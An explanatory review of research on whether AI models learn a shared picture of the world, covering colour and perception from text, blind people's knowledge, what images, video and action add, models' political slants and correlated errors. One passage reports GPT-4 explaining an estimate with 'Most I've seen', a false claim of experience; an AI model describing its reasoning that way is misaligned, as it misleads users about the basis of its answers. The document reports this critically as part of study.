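The best evidence that models grow alike because they learn about the same world comes from comparing vision models with language models. A vision model trained only on pictures can't have copied its arrangement from the text that trained the language model. Human labels don't seem to explain the similarity either. According to Ramidi and Scharp, Luo and colleagues found that vision models trained without labels matched the geometry of words better than models trained with them. A shared world can explain the similarity. Lighthouses and windmills, for example, look alike because both are tall and narrow, and writers describe them as tall for the same reason.

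The defence is reasonable, but the scores suggest that it applies mostly to broad categories. It also doesn't remove the influence of people's choices about what to photograph and what to write about. People often photograph lighthouses on coasts, in daylight and from the ground, and they write about them in connection with ships and storms. The network's design may also have an influence.

### Separating a shared world from shared data

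Agreement between models is evidence of a shared world only if the models would have agreed less without one. In the studies above, all the models learned from records of the same world or the same simulation. The researchers didn't vary the world separately from the way people describe it, though they could do so in a simulation.

Suppose we simulate an island with a few hundred kinds of plant and write two programs that produce reports about it. One writes like a botanist and groups plants by family, while the other writes like a gardener and groups them by use. We then simulate a second island that has plants with the same names but different properties and habitats. Every network learns from its own set of reports, so no two networks share a document. We then measure how similarly they arrange the plant names:

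| Island | Writers | Similarity if it comes from the world | Similarity if it comes from the writers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same | Same type | High | High |
| Same | Different types | High | Low |
| Different | Same type | Low | High |
| Different | Different types | Low | Low |

The middle two rows matter most because they distinguish between the two explanations. If both are partly right, the scores in these rows would show how much each contributes. Any similarity above chance in the last row must come from something else, such as the networks' design or the grammar that all the reports share. Repeating the experiment with different types of network would show how much comes from the design.

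We could also measure accuracy in the simulation, since we know the true properties of every plant. Suppose we made both groups of writers believe that a certain poisonous plant is edible. Networks trained on their reports might then become more similar to each other but match the plants' true properties less closely. If real models gave the same wrong answers, that would be a sign of the same problem.

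A rougher test could use real text. We could train two modern models on separate halves of recent writing, then measure how similar they are to each other and to talkie, using only words for things that people knew before 1931. If talkie matched the modern models almost as well as they matched each other, the modern models' agreement couldn't depend much on recent text. Errors in the transcribed books talkie was trained on would make it less similar to the modern models, so a fair comparison would need modern text with similar errors.

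We could train a vision model on images from cameras left in place to take a picture every few minutes, instead of on ordinary photographs. People would still choose where to put the cameras, but not what appeared in front of them or when. If this model matched the language models as well as one trained on ordinary photographs, people's choice of what to photograph would be a poor explanation for the similarity.

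## Tests of perceptual knowledge, and what images, video and action add

Vision models and language models represent roughly the same things as similar, but both could be wrong. Psychologists have measured how people see, hear and handle things, and these measurements provide a separate check. If a model trained only on text arranges colours by similarity as people do, then text contains at least that much of the information people get from sight. Where such a model fails, images, video or action might supply the missing information.

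### Colours learned from words

CIELAB is a colour space with three coordinates: lightness, position between red and green, and position between blue and yellow. The distance between two points approximates how different the colours look to people. In *Can Language Models Encode Perceptual Structure Without Grounding?*, Abdou, Kulmizev and colleagues (2021) compared this space with the vectors of three text-only models, BERT, RoBERTa and ELECTRA. From a survey in which 51 people named each of 330 coloured chips, they took the 18 most common colour words and gave each the average CIELAB position of the chips that people called by that name.

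They then ranked all the pairs of colour words by similarity, once in the model and once in the colour space, and compared the two rankings with Kendall's tau, which is 1 if the rankings are identical and 0 if they are unrelated. When the colour words appeared in ordinary sentences, BERT and ELECTRA reached about 0.25 at their best layers. With that score, if we pick two pairs of colours at random, the model and the colour space agree on which pair is more alike about 63% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. RoBERTa had the highest score, 0.33, when given single words outside any sentence.

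A second test produced a much more impressive result, but there is a reason to distrust it. The researchers represented each colour chip by a weighted average of BERT's or ELECTRA's vectors for its names, then fitted a linear map from these averages to the chips' CIELAB coordinates. The map accounted for over 70 percentage points more of the variation between chips than the same kind of map did after the researchers shuffled the colours. Simple counts of neighbouring words did nearly as well. However, a linear map could learn where each name belongs and then place a new chip between its names, even if the word vectors contained nothing about colour. Shuffling the colours wouldn't reveal this problem, because it also destroys the link between chips and names.

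The ranking test doesn't have this flaw, and it supports the conclusion that text carries some of the structure of colour and that the models of 2021 had recovered part of it. The models did better on warm colours than on cool ones, and Abdou and colleagues connect this with earlier findings that people communicate warm colours more efficiently. So how well a model represents colours may depend partly on how people talk about them.

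Even a map of colours with a perfect score wouldn't show which of two colours is which if both have the same relations to all the others, as red and orange did in the example of the three flashes. The word "red" also doesn't specify an exact shade, as Cheng and Cotterell's colour game illustrated.

### What people born blind know about appearance

People who have been blind from birth also learn about colour without seeing it. Kim, Elli and Bedny (2019), in *Knowledge of animal appearance among sighted and blind adults*, asked 20 blind and 20 sighted people to sort cards with the names of 30 animals into piles, first by one feature and then by another. The researchers scored two animals as more alike the more often people put them in the same pile. They also measured how easily sighted people could describe each feature, using an index that rises when people use few words and agree on them.

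| Feature | Correlation between blind and sighted groups | Ease of description |
|---|---|---|
| Shape | 0.81 | 0.11 |
| Skin texture | 0.77 | 0.17 |
| Colour | 0.35 | 0.47 |

Blind people did worst on colour, even though it is the easiest feature to describe, which suggests that they didn't learn mainly by remembering descriptions. Kim and colleagues conclude that blind people mostly infer an animal's appearance from what kind of animal it is and where it lives. For example, they know that bats are textured like other mammals and shaped like birds. Colour is hard to infer this way, since close relatives such as polar bears and grizzly bears can differ in colour. When blind participants sorted animals by colour, their piles partly followed biological relatedness, while those of sighted participants didn't.

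Another explanation for the poor result on colour is that sighted people may rarely mention an animal's colour, though they easily could. In a reply to the study, *Sighted people’s language is not helpful for blind individuals’ acquisition*, Ostarek, Van Paridon and Montero-Melis (2019) argue that ordinary language is a poor guide to typical animal colours. If so, the result reflects what people leave out more than the limits of description.

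Inference also gets broad differences right more easily than fine ones. *Haptic Compensation in Blind People’s Conceptual Representations* reports that blind and sighted people in the same experiment both ranked elephants and rhinos above bears and cows in size, but only sighted people ranked bears above cows. Individual blind participants matched a separate sighted group's size ranking about 50 per cent of the time, compared with 81 per cent for sighted participants.

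Blind people are an imperfect stand-in for language models because they can touch things. In *Gestural and Verbal Evidence of Conceptual Representation Differences*, blind and sighted people differed most in what they knew about animals. When asked to represent things with silent gestures, blind people produced fewer gestures than sighted people for animals and for objects too big to handle, but just as many for objects they could handle.

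Hauptman, Keil and colleagues, in *Learning visual appearance from language is mediated by causal intuitive theories* (2025), asked 19 blind people, 59 sighted people and GPT-4 to estimate how many colours various manufactured objects have. Half of the 60 objects were things that benefit from being colourful, such as a fairy-tale book, and each had a partner of the same shape that doesn't, such as an instruction manual. The average correlation with a separate sighted group's estimates was 0.72 for sighted participants and 0.59 for blind participants. GPT-4's estimates had an average correlation of 0.50 with the blind participants' estimates, and the same with the sighted participants'.

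Blind participants often reasoned from an object's purpose, explaining that colours attract a child's attention. In the differences between the two objects in each pair, GPT-4's answers resembled those of blind people (0.60) more than those of sighted people (0.23), though with 30 pairs this is only suggestive. But when GPT-4 had to explain its estimate for instruction manuals, it began, "Most I've seen", which neither it nor a blind participant could truthfully say. It had inferred the colours much as a blind person might but explained its answer as a sighted person would, because sighted people wrote nearly all of its training text.

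### Smell, taste and movement

Xu, Peng and colleagues (2025) looked beyond colour in *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features*, which covered 18 features of about 4,442 words. The human ratings came from two surveys, with 829 and 3,500 participants. Seven features, such as how pleasant or exciting a thing is, didn't refer directly to the senses or to movement. Six were about the senses, including sensations inside the body, and five were about movement, such as how much people experience a flower through actions of the torso. The researchers gave GPT-3.5, GPT-4, PaLM and Gemini the same instructions as the human participants.

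The study compared each model's agreement with individual people to the agreement between one person and another. The models showed no reliable shortfall in 16 of 28 comparisons for the first group of features, 4 of 24 for the senses, and 2 of 20 for movement. All six of those results for the senses and movement came from GPT-4.

The decline was less steady when the researchers compared how people and models arranged the words using all the features in a group at once. For the two OpenAI models, similarity to people was only about 0.02 lower for the senses than for the first group of features, but about 0.21 lower for movement. For the two Google models, it was more than 0.2 lower for both the senses and movement.

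GPT-4 matched people much better than GPT-3.5, especially on features connected with vision. How strongly a feature was connected with vision accounted for 70 per cent of the variation in how much each feature improved, and for 26 per cent when Gemini was compared with PaLM. Xu and colleagues take this as a sign that learning from pictures helped GPT-4 and Gemini, but they say they couldn't isolate its effect because the companies have published so little about how they trained these models.

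Their own figures give a reason for doubt. On taste, GPT-3.5's agreement with people was 2.79 standard deviations below people's agreement with one another, while GPT-4's was 0.05 below. Pictures contain no flavours, so much of the improvement probably came from something else, such as a larger model or better training. Pictures may not have contributed at all. Xu and colleagues classify GPT-4 as a model trained on text and images, but Hauptman and colleagues describe the version they used as trained only on text.

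Low scores may also reflect how a model uses a rating scale. *Contextualized sensorimotor norms* cites a study in which further training on some of the human ratings substantially improved a model's ratings. The model may have already contained most of the information or learned it from people's reports about their bodies, but it didn't need a body to improve.

Chlapanis, Menis Mastromichalakis and Papadimitriou (2026), in *The Grounding Gap*, found that how closely models matched people depended heavily on how they were asked. They tested 21 models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, mainly on abstract words such as "justice". When the models rated words on 14 features, the best reached an average correlation of 0.76 with people, close to the estimated maximum of 0.89. In another experiment, the models freely listed properties for 293 abstract words, and the researchers sorted these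 into four kinds: sensation and movement, emotion and inner states, social life, and mere verbal association. The best correlation with people was only 0.37, against an estimated maximum of 0.97.

The models listed too many verbal associations and too few emotions. Larger models did no better, and models from different companies resembled one another more than they resembled people. The low scores therefore aren't just noise, which would also have made the models differ from one another. This similarity is also a reason to be cautious about measuring objectivity by agreement between models, since here they agreed on a pattern that differs from the human one. Several of these models can process pictures, so training on pictures hasn't supplied whatever is missing.

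Chlapanis and colleagues also found internal features in some models that track categories such as "social". Strengthening these features made the models list more properties in that category. The models had this information but didn't use it as people do.

All of these tests use human experience as the standard. A rating of how much we experience flowers through the torso describes human bodies as much as flowers. A creature with wings would give different ratings, and neither set would be wrong. High scores therefore show that a model represents how the world appears to people, which Bernard Williams thought was one of the things an absolute conception should explain.

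### What pictures add when the words stay the same

A captioned photograph can supply information that text lacks. In the world of three flashes, swapping "red" and "orange" throughout the text changed none of its statistics, but one captioned picture of a red flash would be enough to tell the two words apart. Photographs also show facts that writers rarely state because readers already know them. English speakers often use the phrase "black sheep" but seldom mention that a sheep is white, so a model that estimated the colour of sheep from the frequency of such phrases would get most flocks wrong. A few hundred photographs of sheep in fields would correct the error.

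*Symbols and grounding in large language models* proposes testing whether grounding matters in practice by looking for measurable differences between models with and without it. It argues that if there are none, there is little basis for claiming that grounding matters. Comparing GPT-4 with GPT-3.5 isn't enough, because they differ in many ways besides grounding.

Wu, Wu and colleagues (2026) ran a much better controlled comparison in *More Than Seeing*. They trained pairs of models from scratch on the same text, in the same order. One model in each pair also received the pictures that belonged to some of the text, while the other received the same blank token in place of every piece of every picture. The researchers did this at six model sizes, up to 3 billion active parameters, with as many as 250 billion tokens of plain text and 75 billion tokens of pictures and accompanying text.

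- On plain text, the pictures made almost no difference. The average penalty for wrong predictions changed by no more than about 0.13 per cent in either direction.
- On text that accompanied pictures, blanking them out raised the penalty by between 3 and 4 per cent with the smallest amount of computing and by about 8 per cent with the largest.
- On 15 general language tests, the two kinds of model had similar average scores.
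- On spatial problems described only in words, the models trained with pictures had an advantage on some tasks. In the largest pair, it was most consistent for locating things, navigating and planning a series of moves. It was less consistent for geometry and everyday physics.

These results suggest that a model can learn something about tracking positions from pictures and use it when no picture is given. But the experiment probably underestimates what models can learn from pictures. Wu and colleagues trained both models only to predict text, so neither had to predict what a picture would look like. Pictures could help only where they made the text easier to predict, and writers had already decided what that text would mention. The researchers also note that their results don't show whether training the same models again would produce the same pattern.

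*Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training* (2026) looked for the cause inside the network by identifying a direction in the internal states of models trained on pictures and text, then removing it. The models got worse at spatial problems stated in words but not at logical ones. In some models, training on pictures had only amplified a geometry that was already there, so text had apparently supplied the structure and the pictures had made it easier to use. *Vision-and-Language Training Helps Deploy Taxonomic Knowledge but Does Not Fundamentally Alter It* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion about knowledge of categories, such as the fact that a robin is a bird.

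Training on text helps models with images more than the reverse. *Beyond Language Modeling* (2026) trained models on every combination of 0, 25, 50, 75 and 100 billion tokens of text and of other data such as images. Adding text consistently improved the pictures the models produced, while adding visual data hardly changed how well they handled text.

In *Learning to See Before Seeing*, Han, Tong and colleagues (2025) investigated which kinds of text produce such benefits. They trained language models on different mixtures of text, connected each to a vision network, and trained the combination on a modest number of pictures. Text about the visual world helped a little at first, but adding more soon stopped helping. Computer code, mathematics and scientific writing kept improving the results until they made up about three quarters of the corpus.

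Averages over all the tests hide a difference between two kinds of ability. Training on text heavy in reasoning helped models solve problems that require reasoning about a picture, whichever vision network the researchers attached. Recognising objects and reading printed words depended more on the vision network and on the later training with pictures. Text therefore seems to have improved the models' reasoning about pictures more than their perception of them.

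The differences behind the recommended mixture are small. In a search over 30 mixtures, the best scored 32.7 on average and the worst 30.7. Han and colleagues used a single random starting point throughout. They interpret their findings as support for the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, but a simpler explanation may be enough, since counting, comparing and deducing work the same way in any medium and in any world.

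Networks can also learn a good deal from pictures without words. *Seeing What Tastes Good* (2025) used probes to test whether networks represent the attributes that people assign to familiar things. A vision network trained on unlabeled pictures did about as well as modern language models, and vision networks trained on both pictures and text did better than either. A vision network trained to sort pictures into categories chosen by people did worse than the one trained without labels.

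### What video adds

A still picture of a ball above a table doesn't show whether the ball is rising or falling. Video does, and it can also record events too fast for people to see. Until the 1870s, painters often showed a galloping horse with all four feet off the ground, its front legs stretched forward and its back legs stretched behind. In 1878 Eadweard Muybridge photographed a galloping horse with a row of cameras. His pictures showed that all four feet do leave the ground at once, but when the legs are gathered under the body. Books written before then would have been a poor guide to the position of the legs at that moment, because nobody could see it.

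A network trained on videos of events that follow a physical law may not learn that law. Bingyi Kang and colleagues (2024), in *How Far Is Video Generation from World Model?*, trained networks on simulated videos of simple shapes that moved and collided according to exact laws. Given the first few frames of a new video, the networks continued it almost perfectly when the sizes and speeds were within the range of the training videos. When familiar objects appeared in new combinations, the networks improved with more varied training videos. They failed when sizes and speeds were outside the training range, and neither larger networks nor more videos of the same kind solved the problem.

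The networks' mistakes suggest that they were imitating training examples. After training on slow and fast balls, a network shown a ball moving at medium speed tended to make it slow down or speed up, although nothing had touched it. After training on red balls and blue squares, a network shown a blue ball would turn it into a blue square. Kang and colleagues found that the networks matched new cases to old ones by colour first, although colour doesn't affect motion, and then by size, speed and shape, in that order.

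However, this result covers only one kind of network, and the experiments with simulated planets are a reason for caution. In those experiments, Liu and colleagues got the network to learn a force instead of an ellipse by changing how it received positions and how many it could use. A video network has to learn by itself that a patch of pixels is an object with a position, which is harder still.

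Videos can also look realistic while getting the physics wrong. In 2025, Saman Motamed and colleagues filmed real events, such as collisions and pouring liquids, twice each and asked video models to continue the recordings. A score of 100 per cent meant that a model's video resembled the real one as closely as the second take did. The best model scored about 30 per cent. OpenAI's Sora, whose videos looked the most realistic, scored about 10 per cent. Developers have since replaced all of these models, so the scores are a poor guide to what video models can do now. The finding that visual realism and physical accuracy are unrelated is more likely to hold, because people judge videos by eye and are easily fooled about physics.

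### What action adds

Acting can answer some questions that no amount of watching can. Suppose a caretaker presses two switches together every evening, and a lamp comes on. Either the left switch or the right one could be working the lamp. Every diary and film of those evenings fits both theories, but pressing the left switch alone would show which is true.

The computer scientist Judea Pearl introduced a notation for this difference. P(Y | X) is the probability of Y when we observe X, and P(Y | do(X)) is its probability when we make X happen. In the hall, if we observe that someone has pressed the left switch, the probability that the lamp is on is 1 under both theories. If we press only the left switch ourselves, the probability is 1 under the first theory and 0 under the second.

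Alaswad, Alrahhal and colleagues (2026), in *Why We Need World Models for AGI*, argue from this that language models learn only correlations, because they learn passively from a fixed collection of text. They add that different states of the world can produce the same sentence, which is a version of the earlier problem of hidden causes. A system that predicts the next state from the current state and an action can represent an intervention as the action. They concede that such a system can still mistake a correlation for a cause if all its data come from passive observation.

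The argument is incomplete because much human writing reports interventions. A medical journal describes what happened when doctors gave a drug to randomly chosen patients, and an electrician's manual describes what happens when you press one switch. If the medical report is accurate, a reader who has never treated anyone can learn how likely patients are to recover when given the drug. But the reader can't choose the next experiment. If nobody has pressed the left switch alone and written about it, the reader can't learn the result from text. Language models that write and run programs do choose and perform experiments, but mostly on computers.

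Alaswad and colleagues support their view with a game called FLUX, whose rules they wrote in ordinary language. They turned the rules into a simulator and trained agents in it by trial and error. The agents won about 79 per cent of games, while language models that played from the text won about 11 per cent. But the agents, unlike the language models, had practised and received the exact state of the game. Everything in the simulator came from the written rules, so the text can't have lacked the information. The experiment is better evidence for the value of practice than for a limit on what text contains.

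The networks that Li and colleagues compared predict the effect of each action, so a program can use them to plan. It predicts the results of many sequences of movements and chooses one that should lead to the goal. With the best vision network, this method pushed a block into place in 90 per cent of tests. A larger version of the same vision network didn't reliably help. In the maze, the smallest version reached the goal every time and the larger ones about three times in four.

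Mido Assran, Yann LeCun and colleagues used a similar method with real robots in *V-JEPA 2* (2025). They first trained a network on more than a million hours of internet video, then on less than 62 hours of recordings that included a robot arm's movements. Without further training, it could plan how to pick up and move objects in two laboratories that had supplied none of the recordings. The network apparently learned most of what it needed about objects from video, and a small amount of robot data was enough to connect this learning to the control of an arm.

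People steered the arm by remote control during those 62 hours, so the data recorded other people's interventions, as reports in a medical journal do. The network got feedback on its own actions only when it controlled the arm, comparing each new camera image with its goal and planning again. A robot that chose its movements to test its own predictions would come closer to pressing the left switch alone.

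### Cameras and robots have a perspective too

Photographs reflect human choices, as text does. Someone decided where to point the camera, when to press the button and which pictures to keep. Weddings, for example, are much better documented in photographs than plumbing is. Captions add human categories as well, since someone who writes "weeds by a fence" under a picture of flowering plants has brought back the gardener's category.

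Cameras are built around human eyes. They record three numbers for each point because people have three types of colour receptor. Two paints that reflect quite different mixtures of light can produce the same three numbers, and a network trained on photographs couldn't tell them apart. Many flowers have ultraviolet patterns that bees can see but ordinary cameras don't record. Video can also misrepresent motion. At 24 frames per second, a wheel that turns just under 24 times a second seems to roll slowly backwards.

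Better instruments don't remove the problem entirely, because we need theory to read them. If we fill two thermometers with different liquids and mark them to agree when water freezes and on a hot day, they will usually disagree at temperatures in between. To decide which is right, we need a theory of how liquids expand, and we test that theory partly with thermometers. Data from robots also depends on which tasks people choose for them, and the shape of a robot's gripper determines which differences between objects affect its grip.

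This objection gives much less reason to doubt that pictures help a model than to doubt that they give it a view from nowhere, a claim it does count strongly against. An error that writers share can be corrected by a source that goes wrong in different ways. Writers failed to describe a galloping horse correctly because their eyes were too slow. A camera distorts colours and the motion of wheels, but it is fast enough to capture the gallop. A learner that compares photographs with text, or a robot's sense of touch with both, can find mistakes that no single source would reveal. Comparison would not remove mistakes that all the sources share, or decide between rival theories that fit every possible observation, such as Poincaré's two accounts of space.

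### Whether text is enough

The best-known case for text is Sutskever's argument that predicting text well requires understanding what produced it. In a 2023 interview with the journalist Craig Smith, he said that learning from images is useful but less necessary than many people claim. For example, he said a model can learn from text alone that purple is more like blue than like red, although it would learn this sooner with pictures. By 2025 he was less satisfied with current models, telling Patel that they generalise much worse than people do.

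The philosopher Jacob Browning and LeCun made the opposing case in their essay *AI and the Limits of Language* (2022). They argue that language carries limited information, and that it works between people because they already share a great deal of unspoken knowledge. They conclude that a system trained on language alone will never approximate human intelligence, however long we train it. LeCun still holds this position and has built systems such as V-JEPA 2 as an alternative.

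LeCun also compares the amount of data that children and language models receive. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours. If the optic nerves carry roughly two million bytes a second, the child has received about 10¹⁴ bytes through the eyes, about as much as all the text used to train a large language model. But one moment of vision looks very much like the next, whereas people compress a great deal into a sentence, which weakens the comparison. LeCun replies that a learner needs this repetition to discover regularities. Neither point establishes how much of what the child learns could have come from reading.

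*Language writ large* accepts that language models have no sensory or motor connection between words and things, but suggests that constraints built into language at a large scale might partly explain why their writing seems coherent and deep.

The experiments support different sides on different subjects. Models can learn colour relations, the shapes of animals and the likely number of colours on a book from words, at least roughly. Adding pictures to Wu's models barely changed their predictions of ordinary text, as Sutskever would expect. Xu's results on movement fit Browning and LeCun's view better, since people rarely describe what their torsos do. But GPT-4's improvement on taste shows that it is risky to infer a permanent limit from a model's failure.

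The two sides are also arguing mainly about intelligence, and a model could be very capable and still repeat errors that all writers share. To test for that, we could combine Wu's method with a vintage model. We would train two networks on text from before 1878, and give one of them modern video of animals without captions and the other blank tokens instead. Each would have to predict what comes next in all of its input, not only in the text. Then we would ask each, in words, where a galloping horse's legs are when all its feet are off the ground. If the network trained on video answered correctly and the other didn't, the video would have corrected an error learned from the text. The network trained on video might also predict every frame of the gallop correctly and still give the painters' answer in words. In that case, it would have learned what horses do and what people say about them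 without connecting the two.

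## Surveys of the opinions and errors of models in use

Most people use language models as chatbots, which developers have trained further after pretraining. Outsiders seldom know what went into these models, but they can question them much as pollsters question people. Opinion questions can show whose views a model's answers resemble, and questions with known answers can show whether different models make the same mistakes.

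### Putting a poll to a language model

*Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues, 2023) put 1,498 multiple-choice questions from the Pew Research Center's polls of Americans to nine models from OpenAI and AI21 Labs. It compared the probability each model assigned to each answer with the share of people who chose that answer, both in the American public as a whole and in 60 groups, such as Democrats and people aged 65 or over.

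Their similarity score depends on how far we would have to move the model's probabilities along the scale of answers to match people's answers. It is 1 if the two match and 0 if they are as far apart as possible. Suppose 40, 30, 20 and 10 per cent of people choose the four answers to a question, in order from "a great deal" to "not at all". A model that always gives the second answer scores 0.73. A model that gives every answer a probability of 25 per cent scores 0.83, even if it can't make sense of the question.

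A high score for matching a group's opinions can be misleading. OpenAI's small base model, ada, matched every income group and every political group better than the much larger models did. When the researchers told models to imitate a group, most moved closer to that group's opinions, but ada did not. Ada may have scored well just because it spread its probabilities fairly evenly across the possible answers.

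The way researchers ask a question also affects the answer. *Large Language Models Reflect the Ideology of their Creators* (Buyl, Rogiers and colleagues, 2024) cites evidence that models' answers to direct questions about ideology change with the wording, and that models tend to prefer options in certain positions on the list. Santurkar's team repeated their analysis with other wordings and a different order of options, and their conclusions held.

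Bladon and Bent (2026), in *It's the Humans, Not the Data*, took more steps to remove such effects. They described imaginary disputes between two countries, such as one country shooting down another's aircraft, and asked which country had acted more justifiably, A or B. They swapped the countries and averaged the results, which cancels any preference for a letter. They also asked which country had acted *less* justifiably, and kept only the 31 of 79 scenarios in which the preferred answer usually flipped. Three other wordings of the question changed the strength of the preferences by up to about 30 per cent but never their direction.

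Forcing a model to choose at once made a larger difference. Qwen 2.5, from the Chinese company Alibaba, favoured China at odds of about 18 to 1 when it had to answer immediately. When it could first explain its reasoning in a sentence or two, the odds fell to about 2 to 1, and its final choices were almost evenly split. The same change moved GLM 4, from the Chinese company Zhipu, from nearly neutral to about 12 to 1 against China. GLM also began its replies with a line break, so a test that looked only at the first token would have found almost no probability on either A or B. The size of a preference in such a test is therefore a poor guide to what a model would write in an ordinary conversation.

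Assigning the model a role changes what the survey measures. If the prompt begins "Pretend you are a Democrat", the answers show how the model depicts Democrats. Similarly, "Pretend you are an ordinary voter" would show how it depicts ordinary voters.

### Opinions in America and elsewhere

All nine models that Santurkar and colleagues tested resembled the American public less than any of the 60 demographic groups did. For most models, the gap with the public was about as wide as the one between Democrats and Republicans on climate change. One of the newest models, text-davinci-003, usually assigned more than 99 per cent of its probability to a single answer. For example, it assigned nearly all of its probability to approving of President Biden, though Democrats' opinions of him vary. The models that leaned liberal overall still resembled conservatives on religion.

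Esin Durmus and colleagues extended the method to other countries in *Towards Measuring the Representation of Subjective Global Opinions in Language Models* (2023). By default, their model's answers were closest to those of people in the United States and in some European and South American countries. When asked to answer as someone from a particular country, the model gave answers closer to that country's, though they sometimes reflected stereotypes. Translating the questions into the country's language didn't reliably have the same effect.

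People rarely ask a chatbot to fill in a questionnaire, so Buyl and colleagues instead asked 19 models to describe 3,991 political figures. Each model did this in as many of the six official United Nations languages as it supports. In a new conversation, they showed each model its own description and asked what the writer probably thought of the person, from "very negative" to "very positive". They also tagged each figure with the causes the person supported or opposed.

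How favourably a model described a person depended on both the language of the prompt and where the model's developer was based. Prompts in Russian produced relatively favourable descriptions of critics of the West. Western models were relatively favourable to figures associated with human rights, equality and minorities. The contrast was sharpest between Chinese models prompted in Chinese and American models prompted in English. The American models were more favourable to Hong Kong opposition politicians and Chinese human rights activists, while the Chinese models were more favourable to Soviet, North Korean, Russian and Chinese leaders.

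Models from the same country also differed. Google's Gemini favoured progressive figures more than xAI's Grok did, and Alibaba's model was more positive about the United States and Europe than Baidu's, which is aimed at the Chinese market.

Such differences can arise even when every sentence is true. An accurate description of Edward Snowden, who leaked secret documents about American surveillance in 2013, could begin with the worldwide debate about privacy that followed or with the criminal charges against him, and each opening would give readers a different impression of him.

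Each model judged its own descriptions, which is a weakness of the study. A model might rate a description of a general as "positive" when another model would call the same words "neutral". The researchers subtracted the average rating for each language and region, which removes a tendency to rate everyone generously but not a tendency to favor generals. Having one model judge all the descriptions would have separated differences in how the models describe people from differences in how they rate descriptions, though that judge would have had its own slant.

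### Where a slant comes from

Buyl's team didn't try to identify the causes of the models' slants, because developers disclose too little about how they build their models. A slant could come from the mix of texts in the corpus, the language of the prompt, or post-training.

There is evidence that the training corpus shapes a model's opinions. Bladon and Bent cite Shangbin Feng and colleagues, who found in 2023 that the political content of a model's pretraining text predicts its behaviour on contested topics. In Santurkar's study, the opinions of base models from two companies resembled those of Americans who were moderate, poorer, and Protestant or Catholic. The researchers suggest this is because the models learned from similar snapshots of the internet.

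After training on human feedback, OpenAI's models leaned towards the opinions of liberal, wealthy and well-educated people, which roughly fits the workers whose ratings OpenAI had used in earlier research. Hardly any of those workers were 65 or over, and all nine models matched that age group poorly. OpenAI's base model davinci had a similarity score of 0.77 for both liberals and very conservative people. Text-davinci-003 matched both groups less well, scoring 0.72 for liberals and 0.66 for very conservative people. But the two models also differed in their pretraining, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of feedback.

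Bladon and Bent made a cleaner comparison by testing seven models, each from a different developer, before and after post-training. The table shows the average preferences of the models from the four Chinese developers, converted into odds. A value of 1 means a model was neutral between China and the other countries, and 2 means it favoured China 2 to 1.

| Developer and model | Before post-training | After post-training |
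|---|---|---|
| Alibaba, Qwen 2.5 | 0.86 | 18.4 |
| Baichuan, Baichuan 2 | 0.78 | 1.2 |
| Zhipu, GLM 4 | 0.23 | 0.90 |
| 01.AI, Yi 1.5 | 0.63 | 0.49 |

The three Western models' odds of favouring China all fell, by a factor of between 2 and 8. Six of the seven models therefore moved towards their developer's side, and Yi was the exception. If the direction were random, a split at least that uneven would happen one time in eight. Only Qwen ended up clearly favouring China. GLM's starting point is doubtful, because the published base model may already have had some post-training.

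When Bladon and Bent invented country names, Qwen favoured Zhaodong, which sounds Chinese, and was least favourable to Bretherland, which sounds English. Its preference therefore didn't depend only on facts it had learned about particular countries.

Bladon and Bent conclude that geopolitical bias originates in post-training, but their results also fit another explanation. If the writers in a corpus are evenly divided about China, the base model will learn both points of view and be neutral on average. Post-training could then make one of these the default without teaching the model anything new about either. Bladon and Bent acknowledge that they can't tell whether post-training creates a preference or brings out an existing one. If the second explanation is right, their result is compatible with Feng's, because a model learns the perspectives it can express from the corpus, and post-training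 selects the one it normally expresses.

The language of a prompt can be a clue about who is writing. When the questions were in Chinese instead of English, all seven base models became at least slightly more favourable to China, as we would expect if they were predicting what someone writing in Chinese would say. Five of the seven post-trained models also became more favourable, but the post-trained models' average shift was not reliably larger than that of the base models.

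Switching from English to French had the largest effect on a model from the French company Mistral. The model's odds were about 4 to 1 against France in English and about 1.6 to 1 in favour of France in French. But in English it put only 9 per cent of its probability on A or B, so the 4 to 1 figure is unreliable. These models are all small, with 7 to 9 billion parameters, and larger ones may behave differently.

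### Questions of value, classification and fact

Whether a slant counts against a model's objectivity depends on the kind of question. Two people can agree on every fact about the death penalty, including its effect on crime and how often courts convict the innocent, and still disagree about whether it should exist. There may be no single right answer for a model to converge on, even if it knows every relevant fact. A model's answer to such a question is better evidence of how it was trained than of how well it represents the world.

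The answer to a question of classification, such as the number of planets in the almanacs, follows from the scheme we choose. Schools in most English-speaking countries teach that there are seven continents, while many in Latin America count North and South America as one. A model that gave different numbers in English and Spanish would fail the strict test of independence from perspective, but it wouldn't mislead anyone about where the land is.

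Some questions that seem purely factual depend on how something is classified. In 2005, Chinese surveyors gave the height of Mount Everest as 8,844 metres, measured to the rock, while Nepal used 8,848, which included the snow on top. Once we specify whether to include the snow, only one answer is right, and a model that gave different answers in different languages would be wrong in at least one of them.

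Models' answers to plain factual questions do vary by language. Buyl and colleagues had to compare each description with the person's Wikipedia entry and remove those that didn't match, partly because some models performed worse in some of the languages they supported. In *Cross-Lingual Consistency of Factual Knowledge in Multilingual Language Models* (2023), Jirui Qi and colleagues found that larger models gave more accurate answers in most languages but weren't more consistent across languages. Those models were far weaker than today's. Still, if they had used a single store of facts for every language, their answers should have become more consistent as they learned more, so some of their knowledge was probably tied to the language in which they learned it.

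### When different models choose the same wrong answer

If models made their mistakes independently, we could catch many of them by asking several models the same question. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, tested this using published results from two collections of multiple-choice questions:

| Collection | Models | Questions | Same wrong answer when both are wrong | Expected from random choice |
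|---|---|---|---|---|
| HuggingFace | 349 | 12,032 | 42% | 13% |
| Helm | 71 | 14,042 | 60% | 33% |

Models from the same company or with the same design agreed more often on wrong answers. More accurate models also agreed more often on wrong answers, even when they came from different companies and had different designs.

Random choice is an easy baseline to exceed, because people who write multiple-choice questions try to make some wrong answers tempting. Students who had never met would also choose the same wrong answers more often than chance. Kim and colleagues don't compare the models with people, so their figures show that models' errors aren't independent, but not that models share more errors than people do.

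Some of the apparent shared errors come from faulty questions. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) examined the answers of 37 models to more than 12,000 questions. On seven questions, at least 36 of the models gave the same "wrong" answer. In six of the seven, the official answer was wrong or more than one option was correct. Such cases were rare, and the official answer was usually right even on the 160 questions that every model got wrong. Faulty questions may still explain part of Kim's result for accurate models. These models get fewer of the sound questions wrong, so faulty ones make up a larger share of their apparent errors.

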